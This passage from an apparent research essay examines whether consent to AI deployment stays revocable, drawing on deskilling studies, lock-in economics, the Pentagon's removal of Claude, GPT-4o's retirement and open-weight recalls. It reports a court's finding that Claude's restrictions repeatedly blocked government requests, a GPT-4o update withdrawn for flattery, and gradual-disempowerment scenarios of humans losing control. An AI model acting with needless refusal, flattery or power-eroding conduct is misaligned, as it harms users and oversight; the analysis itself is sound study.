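The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so their results don't show what happens after a withdrawal. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that comes closer, because it followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimeters wide.

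Among less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% before the AI to 39.5% with it, and was 36.3% after its removal. Among experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the AI, and 27.2% after. Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once the AI is gone.

The trial could have missed a modest loss of skill. The less experienced doctors had well over a year of further learning, which might have hidden a decline. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors had gained nothing from the AI, so perhaps they never relied on it. Learning with AI from the start is not necessarily harmful. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that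 such training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, though they assessed only six endoscopists.

### Do people refuse to go back?

People may become unwilling to work without AI long before they become unable to. In August 2025, METR, a research organization that measures what AI can do, began an experiment with 57 experienced open-source programmers (METR, 2026). The programmers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. In a survey, 30% to 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One programmer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

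These programmers had not obviously lost any ability. One reported avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. But reluctance also raises the cost of withdrawal. A city that had kept its caseworkers might have to pay them more to go back to reading every bank statement themselves.

This reluctance also made the experiment's results unreliable. METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for programmers from an earlier study and by 4% for new recruits, but neither result was clearly different from zero. The true savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing from the experiment. Residents who want to compare their AI with caseworkers could face the same problem, because as people grow dependent on a system, it becomes harder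 to find anyone willing to go without it for a comparison.

Italy withdrew access to ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, when its data-protection authority blocked the service over privacy concerns. The ban lasted until late that month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the activity of over 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing new software fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Broader measures of their output did not change significantly.

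Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced that analysis with one of more than 36,000 users, and the drop largely disappeared. The ban had no significant effect on overall output, although Italians became about a third less likely to close an "issue", such as a bug report, on a given day. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT, perhaps because they no longer lost time to its mistakes.

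The ban was a weak test of dependence. ChatGPT was less than five months old, other AI coding tools still worked, and people could get around the block with a virtual private network. The study covered only four working days after the ban began.

None of these studies shows lasting dependence. The Italian ban caused a short disruption at most, and the Norwegian doctors worked about as well after losing their AI as before. The Polish study is the most worrying, but it measured doctors who still had the AI on other days. In all four studies, however, the people who lost access to AI had first learned to work without it, and their jobs still existed. Much of the city's exit cost would come from caseworkers who had left and others who had never been trained. The evidence therefore suggests that withdrawal is fairly easy after a few months, but we can't conclude much from it about withdrawal after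 ten years.

### What if the economy no longer needs people?

Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry about dependence from single workplaces to whole societies. They argue that economies and governments stay roughly in line with what people want because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because neither can function without people. In the United States, pay for labor has stayed at around 60% of gross domestic product for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Cafés serve people coffee because people have money, and most people have money because someone needs their work.

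Governments have needed people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which gave even autocrats a reason to educate them. Kulveit and colleagues think this helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations.

If AI does the work, governments and companies lose much of their reason to look after people, and people become less able to influence them deliberately. Workers who aren't needed can't achieve much by striking. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to anyone else, and those companies can spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion. This can happen without any AI seeking power. In the milder version, people keep getting richer but lose their say over where the economy goes. In the worst version, they can no longer afford food and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively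 irreversible and might even lead to human extinction.

A proposal for taxing AI, *Position* (2026), compares this future to countries that depend on oil revenue. Their governments earn most of their income without their citizens' labor, so they have less incentive to look after those citizens. The comparison is rough. *Position* says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that institutions can survive such income if people build them first, which would support the proposal's advice to pass the tax before governments stop caring about their citizens.

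Pensioners also fit the theory poorly. Most do no paid work, yet democratic governments treat them rather well because they vote. But the workers who pay for their pensions expect to retire too. We don't know how generous a democracy would be if hardly anyone did paid work.

Economic dependence can make withdrawal more expensive and also weaken people's power to demand it, which matters for the consent argument. Residents who want the AI removed need some way to make the council listen. If the city's income comes mainly from AI companies, the council has a reason to side with the supplier even when a clear majority wants the system gone.

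### Would people really let this happen?

The online essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that people may stop earning wages but doubts that humanity as a whole would lose economic power. Humans would still own the companies and machines, could have AI invest their money, and could tax AI systems' earnings. The essay predicts that, unless AI is misaligned, power would end up with a few owners and officials. It is hard to see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control when they could ask a truthful AI what was coming. The essay estimates that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

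This disagreement matters a great deal for forecasting but less for consent, because residents can't withdraw an AI any more easily if a few shareholders control it than if nobody does. Most people own little capital, and those who live on income from capital need the state to protect their property. If they lose their savings and their labor is worthless, they can't rebuild them from wages as a worker could.

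Another, more relevant objection in the essay is that people who lose power gradually will understand the problem better as it develops and can respond then, with help from AI. But the city's council understands its AI perfectly well in year 5, when withdrawal is no longer worthwhile. Waiting is safe only if people learn faster than exit costs grow. In the essay's favor, the reasons to act may grow too. The city loses a steady 20 units a year, but people losing control of a whole economy would gain more and more by getting it back.

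The essay also warns against treating every handover of decisions to AI as a loss. People can be selfish and incompetent, and an AI with good values might serve them better than they serve themselves. In the city, there is a 70% chance that the AI fits, in which case residents have no reason to withdraw. But the council must decide whether to keep its caseworkers before it knows which kind of AI it has.

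Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would counteract it, such as serious opposition from society. People respond to what they believe is happening. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they rush to take out their money and it does fail. Fear of AI could similarly provoke conflict, and perhaps reverse the trend toward disempowerment, well before AI could replace most workers.

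Jedlička is surely right that some people will resist. Kulveit and colleagues consider this possibility but expect economic pressure to weaken resistance over time. Jedlička himself lists lock-in among the social processes that such scenarios should include. When people resist may therefore matter as much as whether they do. In the city example, a protest that ends the AI saves 100 units if it happens after year 2 but loses 100 if it happens after year 6.

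### Is AI like a sunshade that nobody dares to remove?

Solar geoengineering is the standard example of a technology that becomes dangerous to stop using, because its sulfate particles mask warming but leave the greenhouse gases in place. Suppose the gases would warm the planet by 0.2 degrees Celsius per decade, and spraying hides all of that warming for fifty years. If spraying then stopped and the hidden degree of warming arrived within ten years, the planet would warm about five times as fast as it would have without spraying. Crops and forests that might have adapted to slow warming could fail under this rapid warming, which researchers call termination shock.

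Like the city's exit cost, the shock gets worse the longer people use the technology, even if the technology works no better or worse than before. But a benefits AI leaves the city with a growing shortage of staff, offices and software, not a backlog of claims. The AI decides each claim as it comes in, so if the city switches it off after ten years, caseworkers face only that month's claims. The city can fix the shortage while the AI is still running, and then switch it off with little disruption. Geoengineers could also reduce their spraying slowly, but that would only spread the hidden warming over more years. To avoid the warming altogether, somebody would have to remove the gases.

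A city can also stop using an AI on its own, whereas no country could exempt itself from sudden global warming. The city could borrow caseworkers from a neighbor or copy another city's procedures. Withdrawing alone gets harder as more cities adopt the same AI, because there are fewer caseworkers to borrow.

The comparison would be closer if the AI let the city's rules grow out of control. Suppose the council adds fifty rules a year because the AI can apply them at no extra cost. After ten years, a caseworker without the AI would need days to decide one claim. The AI would have masked the complexity, much as the particles mask the warming, and staff would face all of it at once if the AI stopped. Even then, the council could repeal the rules before stopping the AI, which is much easier than cleaning the atmosphere.

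### When does staying stop counting as consent?

In year 5, the residents know that their AI suits them poorly, but they keep it because leaving would cost 150 units and save only 100. This leaves open whether they still consent to it.

The difficulty of withdrawing does not by itself make consent invalid, since a patient who would die without a drug can still validly agree to take it. But the patient's doctor did not make her ill, whereas the city's deployment itself made withdrawal harder, because the council let go of the caseworkers whom residents would now need. Nobody has threatened these residents, but if they should have had a working alternative, they are in much the same position as people who have been coerced.

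One test of whether residents permit the AI is whether they would keep it if removing it cost nothing. A tenant who loves her apartment would stay even if she could afford to move. Residents who keep the AI only because removing it would cost too much are more like Hume's man on the ship, who would drown if he left. Their choice shows that they prefer the AI to the cost of removing it, but not that they permit it.

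The council could put this test to a vote with two questions. Would you keep the AI if replacing it were free? If not, would you be willing to pay what replacing it would cost? If most residents answered "no" to both, the city might reasonably keep the AI for the time being, but the council could not claim that residents approved of it. People may answer the first question carelessly because it doesn't require them to give anything up. Even so, the two questions would give a more accurate measure of approval than a single question that mixes approval with the fear of disruption.

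A supporter of the AI could reply that residents accepted the growing exit cost when they approved the system, as travelers accept that a cheap ticket is nonrefundable. This is fair if the council published realistic figures before the first vote. Residents who knew that leaving would stop being financially worthwhile after year 4 have less to complain about when that happens. But accepting a risk of getting stuck doesn't mean permitting everything that follows. The reply also doesn't work for people who moved to the city later or for claimants who voted against the AI from the start.

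The difficulty of withdrawing also depends on who would pay for it. If leaving requires a tax increase, residents can weigh that against the harm to claimants. They may decide to keep the AI, which may be hard on the claimants, but they can still withdraw if they are willing to pay. If leaving means three months without housing payments, the claimants bear the cost. They might then vote to keep an AI that treats them unfairly, because a missed rent payment would hurt them sooner than another unfair decision.

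Staying is fairly clearly not consent when the people harmed by an AI would suffer even more from its removal, and those who deployed it could have prevented this. The claimants' vote to keep the AI would then be rational, but the council should not count it as permission. No particular number of units marks the point where staying stops being consent.

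## How do AI systems become entrenched, and what happens when someone tries to remove them?

An AI system becomes entrenched when contracts, procedures, software and interested parties come to hold it in place. This can happen even if nobody loses any skills. A city that had kept all its caseworkers might still find its benefits AI hard to remove. The supplier's contract may have three years left. The city's payment software may accept claims only in the format the AI produces, and officials handling appeals may have to start from the AI's fraud score. The council probably also employs a few people whose whole job is to manage the AI.

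### How an early lead becomes permanent

Economists explain part of this process through increasing returns, meaning that a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Each new customer of an AI supplier reports faults that the supplier can fix, gives other companies a reason to write compatible software, and trains staff who may later work for another customer. W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) how such a product can take over a market by chance.

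Suppose cities buy AI systems to handle benefits one at a time, in random order, from supplier A or supplier B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, and each city values getting its preferred product at 10 units. Each earlier sale of a product adds 1 unit to its value. While the two suppliers have similar numbers of customers, each city buys the product it prefers, so A's lead rises and falls at random. Once A is 11 customers ahead, a city that prefers B gains 11 units by choosing A and loses only 10. From then on, every city buys A. In Arthur's model, one product is certain to take over the market eventually, but nobody can predict which.

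The winner may be the worse product in the long run. Suppose the first city would get 10 units of value from A and 4 from B, and each sale of A adds 1 unit to A's value, while each sale of B would add 3 to B's. The first city chooses A, and so does every city after it. By the fifth city, A is worth 14 units, but B would have been worth 16 if the first four cities had bought it. The fifth city would now need a subsidy of more than 10 units to choose B, and the amount grows with each further sale of A.

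Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that people often get stuck with inferior technology. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they examined the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, which typists supposedly kept even though August Dvorak's layout was faster. They found that much of the evidence for Dvorak's layout came from a poorly controlled US Navy study in which Dvorak may have been involved. A later, more careful study for the US government found no advantage in retraining typists to use his layout.

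Their *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) argues more generally that a market has failed only if people could have known about a better option and could have reached it at a cost worth paying. If people can see that a rival product is better, someone usually stands to profit from moving them to it. In the example, supplier B could have paid the first city a little over 6 units and the second a little over 3. The two products would then have been level, with B improving faster.

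This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that an old system still in use must be wasteful. It is a weaker reply to the argument about consent. In year 5 of the earlier example, the city would spend 150 units to leave and save only 100, so by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard it is right to stay. But the residents are still living under an AI that they would remove if removal were free. The claimants, who might gain most from a change, can't do what supplier B could, because they have no money to offer the council.

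The buyers in Arthur's model also choose only once and never try to leave. To find out how hard it is to remove an entrenched AI, we need cases where someone tried to.

### The Pentagon removes Claude

The largest documented attempt to remove an AI system took place in 2026, when the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) removed Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

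That fall, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was written without anticipating the surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that no supplier should be able to veto the military's operational decisions.

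On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the same day that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Vincent (2026) notes in a DefenseScoop article on the court fight that the government typically reserves this label for foreign adversaries. Hegseth said Anthropic would keep providing its services for no more than six months.

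Those six months would have ended on August 27, but the deadline moved, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*. A memo in early March gave the department 180 days, until September 2. A nearly identical memo on April 2 restarted the 180 days, which moved the deadline to September 29. The Air Force did not issue its own order until May 21. The March memo also allowed exemptions from the deadline for critical work where "no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

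Many users did not want to stop using Claude. In March, Air Force Times carried a Reuters report in which Pentagon staff and contractors called it better than the alternatives. Some staff were "slow-rolling" its replacement. One official said people were using Excel to search large datasets by hand, a job Claude had previously done. The head of RunSafe Security, a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

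Some of this delay came from doubt that the withdrawal would last. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, expecting the government and Anthropic to settle before the deadline. Contractors wondered whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. This is sensible for each of them, but it slows any withdrawal that people think may be temporary.

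A source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on classified networks, told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). But staff had to disconnect Claude from other software piece by piece, and any replacement needed security approval. Users had also learned where Claude tended to go wrong, and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that they would keep checking for those mistakes while the new model made different ones.

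The hardest system to change was probably Maven, Palantir's platform for analyzing intelligence and targeting weapons. Developers had built many of its workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir needed to rebuild parts of the software. The military was also using Anthropic's products in its operations in Iran. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to something else, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Smaller contractors had to find out whether they used Claude at all, since software they had bought from other companies might depend on it.

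### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled on August 27 that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism of the government. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down its models once the military has them. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts lawfully.

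Her ruling did not lift the ban by itself because the other case was still open (SiliconANGLE, *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models*, 2026). On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority observed that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). It held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. The majority was also concerned that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

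Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support. The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to the rehearing.

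The Pentagon continued removing Claude during the legal dispute. On September 10 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the move off Anthropic's products was complete and that Maven had switched "months ago". He expected to finish by the end of the month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cites an October 5 BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products, and adds that the removal took longer than planned because so many systems contained Claude.

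Michael was speaking for one side of a lawsuit, so his figures may not be fully reliable. Still, the whole process seems to have taken a little over seven months, which is longer than Hegseth allowed but much shorter than the 12 to 18 months the contractor had estimated for certification alone.

### What did the Pentagon give up?

The Pentagon kept using AI after giving up one supplier. On February 27, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI, a rival, announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. On August 31, the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT had first gone through months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

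Increasing returns can make people dependent on a particular product or on a whole kind of product. An office with workflows written for Claude depends on Claude. It can also come to depend on AI in general, because its managers expect a summary within minutes or its datasets are too large for anyone to read, and that dependence remains when it changes suppliers. One official told Vincent that at the Pentagon in September, when the removal of Claude was almost complete, his team could not bring him any piece of work until they had run it through AI at least once.

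The case is therefore fairly strong evidence that a determined customer can remove an entrenched model within months, but weak evidence that it could stop using AI. The Pentagon also had a direct order from the president and several suppliers competing for its business, which a city might lack. But a city doesn't need to certify software for classified networks in the middle of a war.

It is hard to tell how much quality the Pentagon lost. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. In March, a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another official said he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government computers, but he blamed GenAI.mil, which did not let him build AI agents or use AI in his inbox.

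The government also did not break with Anthropic completely. In April, news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had started using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity capabilities. An organization can evidently adopt a supplier's new product while removing its old one.

Whether changing suppliers counts as withdrawing consent depends on what people object to. If residents dislike their benefits AI because it puts catching fraud ahead of helping families, another supplier's AI with different priorities might satisfy them. If they don't want any AI to judge claims, changing suppliers won't resolve their objection. The Pentagon objected to one company's restrictions, so a new supplier could fully resolve its objection. The people whom the military might watch or target had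 no say in choosing either supplier, yet the terms that matter to them could change with the supplier. According to Scientific American, OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then added limits on surveillance after a public backlash.

### OpenAI retires GPT-4o twice

Sometimes the provider removes a system that its users want to keep. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

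On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced it would again retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, on February 13. It said it had improved the personality of its newer models in response to the earlier complaints, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Thousands of people signed a petition to keep it, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

The 0.1% figure makes GPT-4o look less popular than it was. Only paying customers could choose it, so its share among people who could must have been higher. Those customers also had to select it manually, because OpenAI had made a newer model the default. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

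Huiqian Lai's *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026) analyzes 1,482 social media posts about the first retirement of GPT-4o. Some people had made the model part of their work, and others had become attached to it as a companion. Lai found that taking away users' choice helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest about their rights. People who join an online campaign are not typical users, so the study is better evidence of why people protested than of how many depended on the model.

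Unlike the first, OpenAI's second attempt came with 15 days' notice and a closer substitute, and most users had already moved by then. Together, these differences probably explain why the removal failed in August but succeeded in February, though we can't tell which mattered most.

Hosted models are easy to withdraw, but the case also shows that the provider controls their withdrawal. The supplier of the city's benefits AI could likewise replace the version that residents approved with one that has different priorities. The residents' approval of the old version would not automatically cover the new one.

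### Does relying on a system give people a claim to it?

In property law, permission to use someone's land is normally revocable. But many courts treat it as irrevocable once someone has reasonably made a large investment in the belief that it would last, if the owner could have foreseen this. In *Holbrook v. Taylor* (1976), the Taylors had used their neighbors' private road, with permission, while building a $25,000 house. When the neighbors later tried to close the road, the Supreme Court of Kentucky held that they no longer could. Courts in some other American states reject the rule because it gives people lasting rights over land without a written agreement.

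Some GPT-4o users had also put a lot of effort into carefully tested instructions or months of conversation. But they paid by the month for a service that OpenAI changed often, so they had little reason to assume that any one model was permanent. Their claim became somewhat stronger after August 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said users would get plenty of notice before any future retirement. His promise supports a claim to notice, and people can reasonably disagree about whether 15 days was plenty.

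The Taylors' case does not support a claim to keep GPT-4o forever. Their neighbors only had to leave open a road they had allowed the Taylors to use, while OpenAI would have had to keep running the model on its own computers indefinitely, which is much more demanding.

Attachment to an AI companion is harder to compare with a house. Losing GPT-4o may have hurt some people more than losing money would. But a provider can have good reasons to end an attachment that users want to keep. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

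Reliance could be a serious problem for the argument that consent must stay revocable. In the city, the supplier, the landlords and the bank have all come to rely on the AI. If their reliance were enough to make the residents' permission irrevocable, a supplier could make its AI permanent by quickly getting many people to depend on it.

The property rule does not go that far, because reliance must be reasonable. A supplier that knows residents may end the deployment can't reasonably build its business on the assumption that they won't. The rule also binds only the owner who gave permission, and many claimants never gave any. Dougherty's test for irrevocable consent supports the same conclusion, since a family that depends on housing support has a great deal to lose. A landlord could fairly ask for three months' notice before the city switches off its AI, but he could not fairly insist that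 the city keep using it to judge his tenants.

### What remains after a system is gone?

Public bodies cancel automated systems fairly often, so SyRI in the Netherlands and Smart Check in Amsterdam were not isolated cases. *Automating Public Services* (Redden et al., 2022) identified 61 systems that governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled, including systems for detecting welfare fraud and assessing risks to children. The reasons included doubts about whether the systems worked, legal challenges, protests and critical reporting.

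Removing a system may leave many of its effects in place. Upol Ehsan and colleagues call these effects the "algorithmic imprint" in their 2022 paper of the same name. Their example is the algorithm that British exam authorities used in 2020 to adjust A-level grades after the pandemic forced them to cancel the exams. Students around the world protested, and the authorities dropped the algorithm within days of publishing the grades. In 47 interviews over more than a year in Bangladesh, where many students take A-levels, Ehsan and colleagues found that the removal had not undone the algorithm's effects on students, teachers and parents.

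This is partly because people adapt their work to an algorithm. Schools had estimated grades and ranked their students to supply the algorithm with data. When the authorities dropped it, they fell back on the schools' estimates, which teachers had prepared expecting the algorithm to adjust them.

Something similar would happen in the city if the council switched off its AI but left the fraud scores in claimants' files. A caseworker who saw a high score might look harder for reasons to refuse the claim. The council might also have set next year's budget on the assumption that refusals would stay as high as they were under the AI.

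Withdrawing consent cannot reverse some of these effects, such as a family losing its home. But a council that still uses the old scores is letting the AI influence its decisions, so it has not fully respected the withdrawal. It could delete the scores, or at least hide them from caseworkers.

The Pentagon has a harder version of this problem, because its developers used Claude Code widely to write software, and those programs will remain after Claude is removed. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Reuters that contractors might struggle to make sure their software contained no open-source code originating from Anthropic. The remaining code may hardly matter if it belongs to an ordinary program that works and that its owners can read and change, but it matters more if nobody understands the program without asking Claude.

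### Which removals do we hear about?

These cases may make removal look easier than it usually is. Redden and colleagues searched for systems that governments had cancelled, so their list cannot show how many others governments wanted to cancel but couldn't.

Suppose there are 100 AI systems that are easy to remove and 100 that are deeply entrenched. Agencies try to remove 40 of the easy ones and succeed with 36. They try to remove only 5 of the entrenched ones and succeed with 2. A researcher who collects cancelled systems will find 38, of which 36 were easy to remove. Even a researcher who learns of every attempt will calculate an overall success rate of 84% (38 out of 45), although the rate for entrenched systems is only 40%. The other 95 entrenched systems may be even harder to remove, if difficulty discouraged agencies from trying.

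The evidence is also somewhat biased in the other direction, because a removal that provokes a lawsuit is more likely to make the news than an office quietly letting a software license expire. We know so much about Claude's removal because the two sides fought over it in court, and about GPT-4o's because its users protested in public. An ordinary removal might be less dramatic and cheaper than either.

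Cases in which nobody tries to remove an AI system probably leave the fewest traces. A council official might ask the supplier what it would cost to leave, see the figure and drop the idea. The only record would be an email, and the council's accounts would not show that anyone had wanted to remove the system.

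## Can a model be withdrawn once its weights are public?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and nobody has a full list of who does. By contrast, OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because it had never released the weights, and the Pentagon could remove Claude because it could find out which of its own systems used the model.

### What does a developer give up?

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger one took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 240 years on a single chip. Anyone can download the resulting file of about 65 gigabytes in an hour and a half over a 100-megabit connection. The smaller model takes less than twenty minutes to download and runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

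According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its own model can still monitor and limit use, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off particular users and discontinue the model after release. The developer loses all of these powers over any copy that someone downloads. Whoever has the copy can retrain it for another purpose, remove its safety features, connect it to other software or pass it on, and the developer may never find out.

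When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it warned in the model card that determined attackers could retrain the models to get around their refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or "revoke access". By March 2026, people were downloading the larger model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

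A developer can withdraw a hosted model by switching it off. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), so it switched both models off for everyone. It complied the same day, although it objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) to recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order could not have removed the copies people had already downloaded.

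### Microsoft deletes WizardLM-2

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers announced three language models called WizardLM-2 and put the weights of two of them on Hugging Face. They deleted the weights within hours. The team apologized and said it had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. It promised to finish the test quickly and publish the models again.

By then several people had downloaded the weights and uploaded them elsewhere. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could effectively remove the model from the internet. Companies that run models for paying customers also had copies. OctoAI, which had just launched the larger model when Microsoft withdrew it, published its own toxicity tests. DeepInfra's *WizardLM-2-7B* page still offered the smaller model when the site was advertising Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a much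 later model.

The researchers had withdrawn little beyond their own web pages. They could still fully withhold only the third model, whose weights they had not yet published. They had published the other two under the Apache 2.0 license, which describes its copyright permission as "perpetual" and "irrevocable", so companies that kept offering those models were doing what the license allowed.

The case is better evidence of how fast copies spread than of how much harm they do. The team deleted WizardLM-2 because of a missing test, not because anyone had found it dangerous, and the larger model was a modified version of Mixtral-8x22B, which was already public. Microsoft therefore had little reason to try to remove every copy, and we can't tell how much a more determined recall would have achieved.

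### What could a recall still reach?

A recall would start with the services most people use to get and run models. Hugging Face could delete the copies it finds, cloud companies could refuse to run the model, and law-abiding businesses could stop using it. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a US ban on a dangerous open model could work this way. People would need to download the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run the model on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to US law. He compares such a ban to gun control, which he thinks greatly improves public safety even though some criminals still get guns.

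This argument is more convincing for large models than for small ones. The largest open models need far more memory than a home computer has, so many users must rent machines. But a fairly ordinary laptop can run gpt-oss-20b, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best AI within a year or less. MacCarthy also accepts that US law cannot easily reach computers and users abroad. He hopes cooperation with China could close this gap.

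Suppose 10,000 organizations use an open model and 99% of them obey a recall. The recall could prevent most accidents and careless misuse. But any of the remaining 100 organizations could upload the weights again, so someone who wants to use the model for a crime can probably still find it.

Licenses give developers little extra power. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 open models carry permissive licenses. Traditional permissive licenses cannot restrict what people use a model for. Stricter terms are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's license prohibited.

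A developer can also stop offering the model and replace it with a safer one. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests both. Ending downloads slows a model's spread, and a good replacement makes it obsolete sooner. This should work fairly well on ordinary users, who usually want the newest model, but it won't work on people who prefer the old model because of its faults.

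If the city uses an open-weight model for its benefits AI, a court can still order it to stop, as the Hague court did with SyRI. The European Commission's power under the EU AI Act to have a model recalled would likewise affect companies it can identify. Publishing weights prevents withdrawal mainly when the people running a copy are hidden, abroad or willing to break the law.

### How far do open models trail closed ones?

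Nobody can recall an open model, and this matters more the closer open models come to hosted ones in capability. In early 2026, the best open models were only about four months behind hosted ones, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index. In July, Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, had shocked Silicon Valley by approaching the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost.

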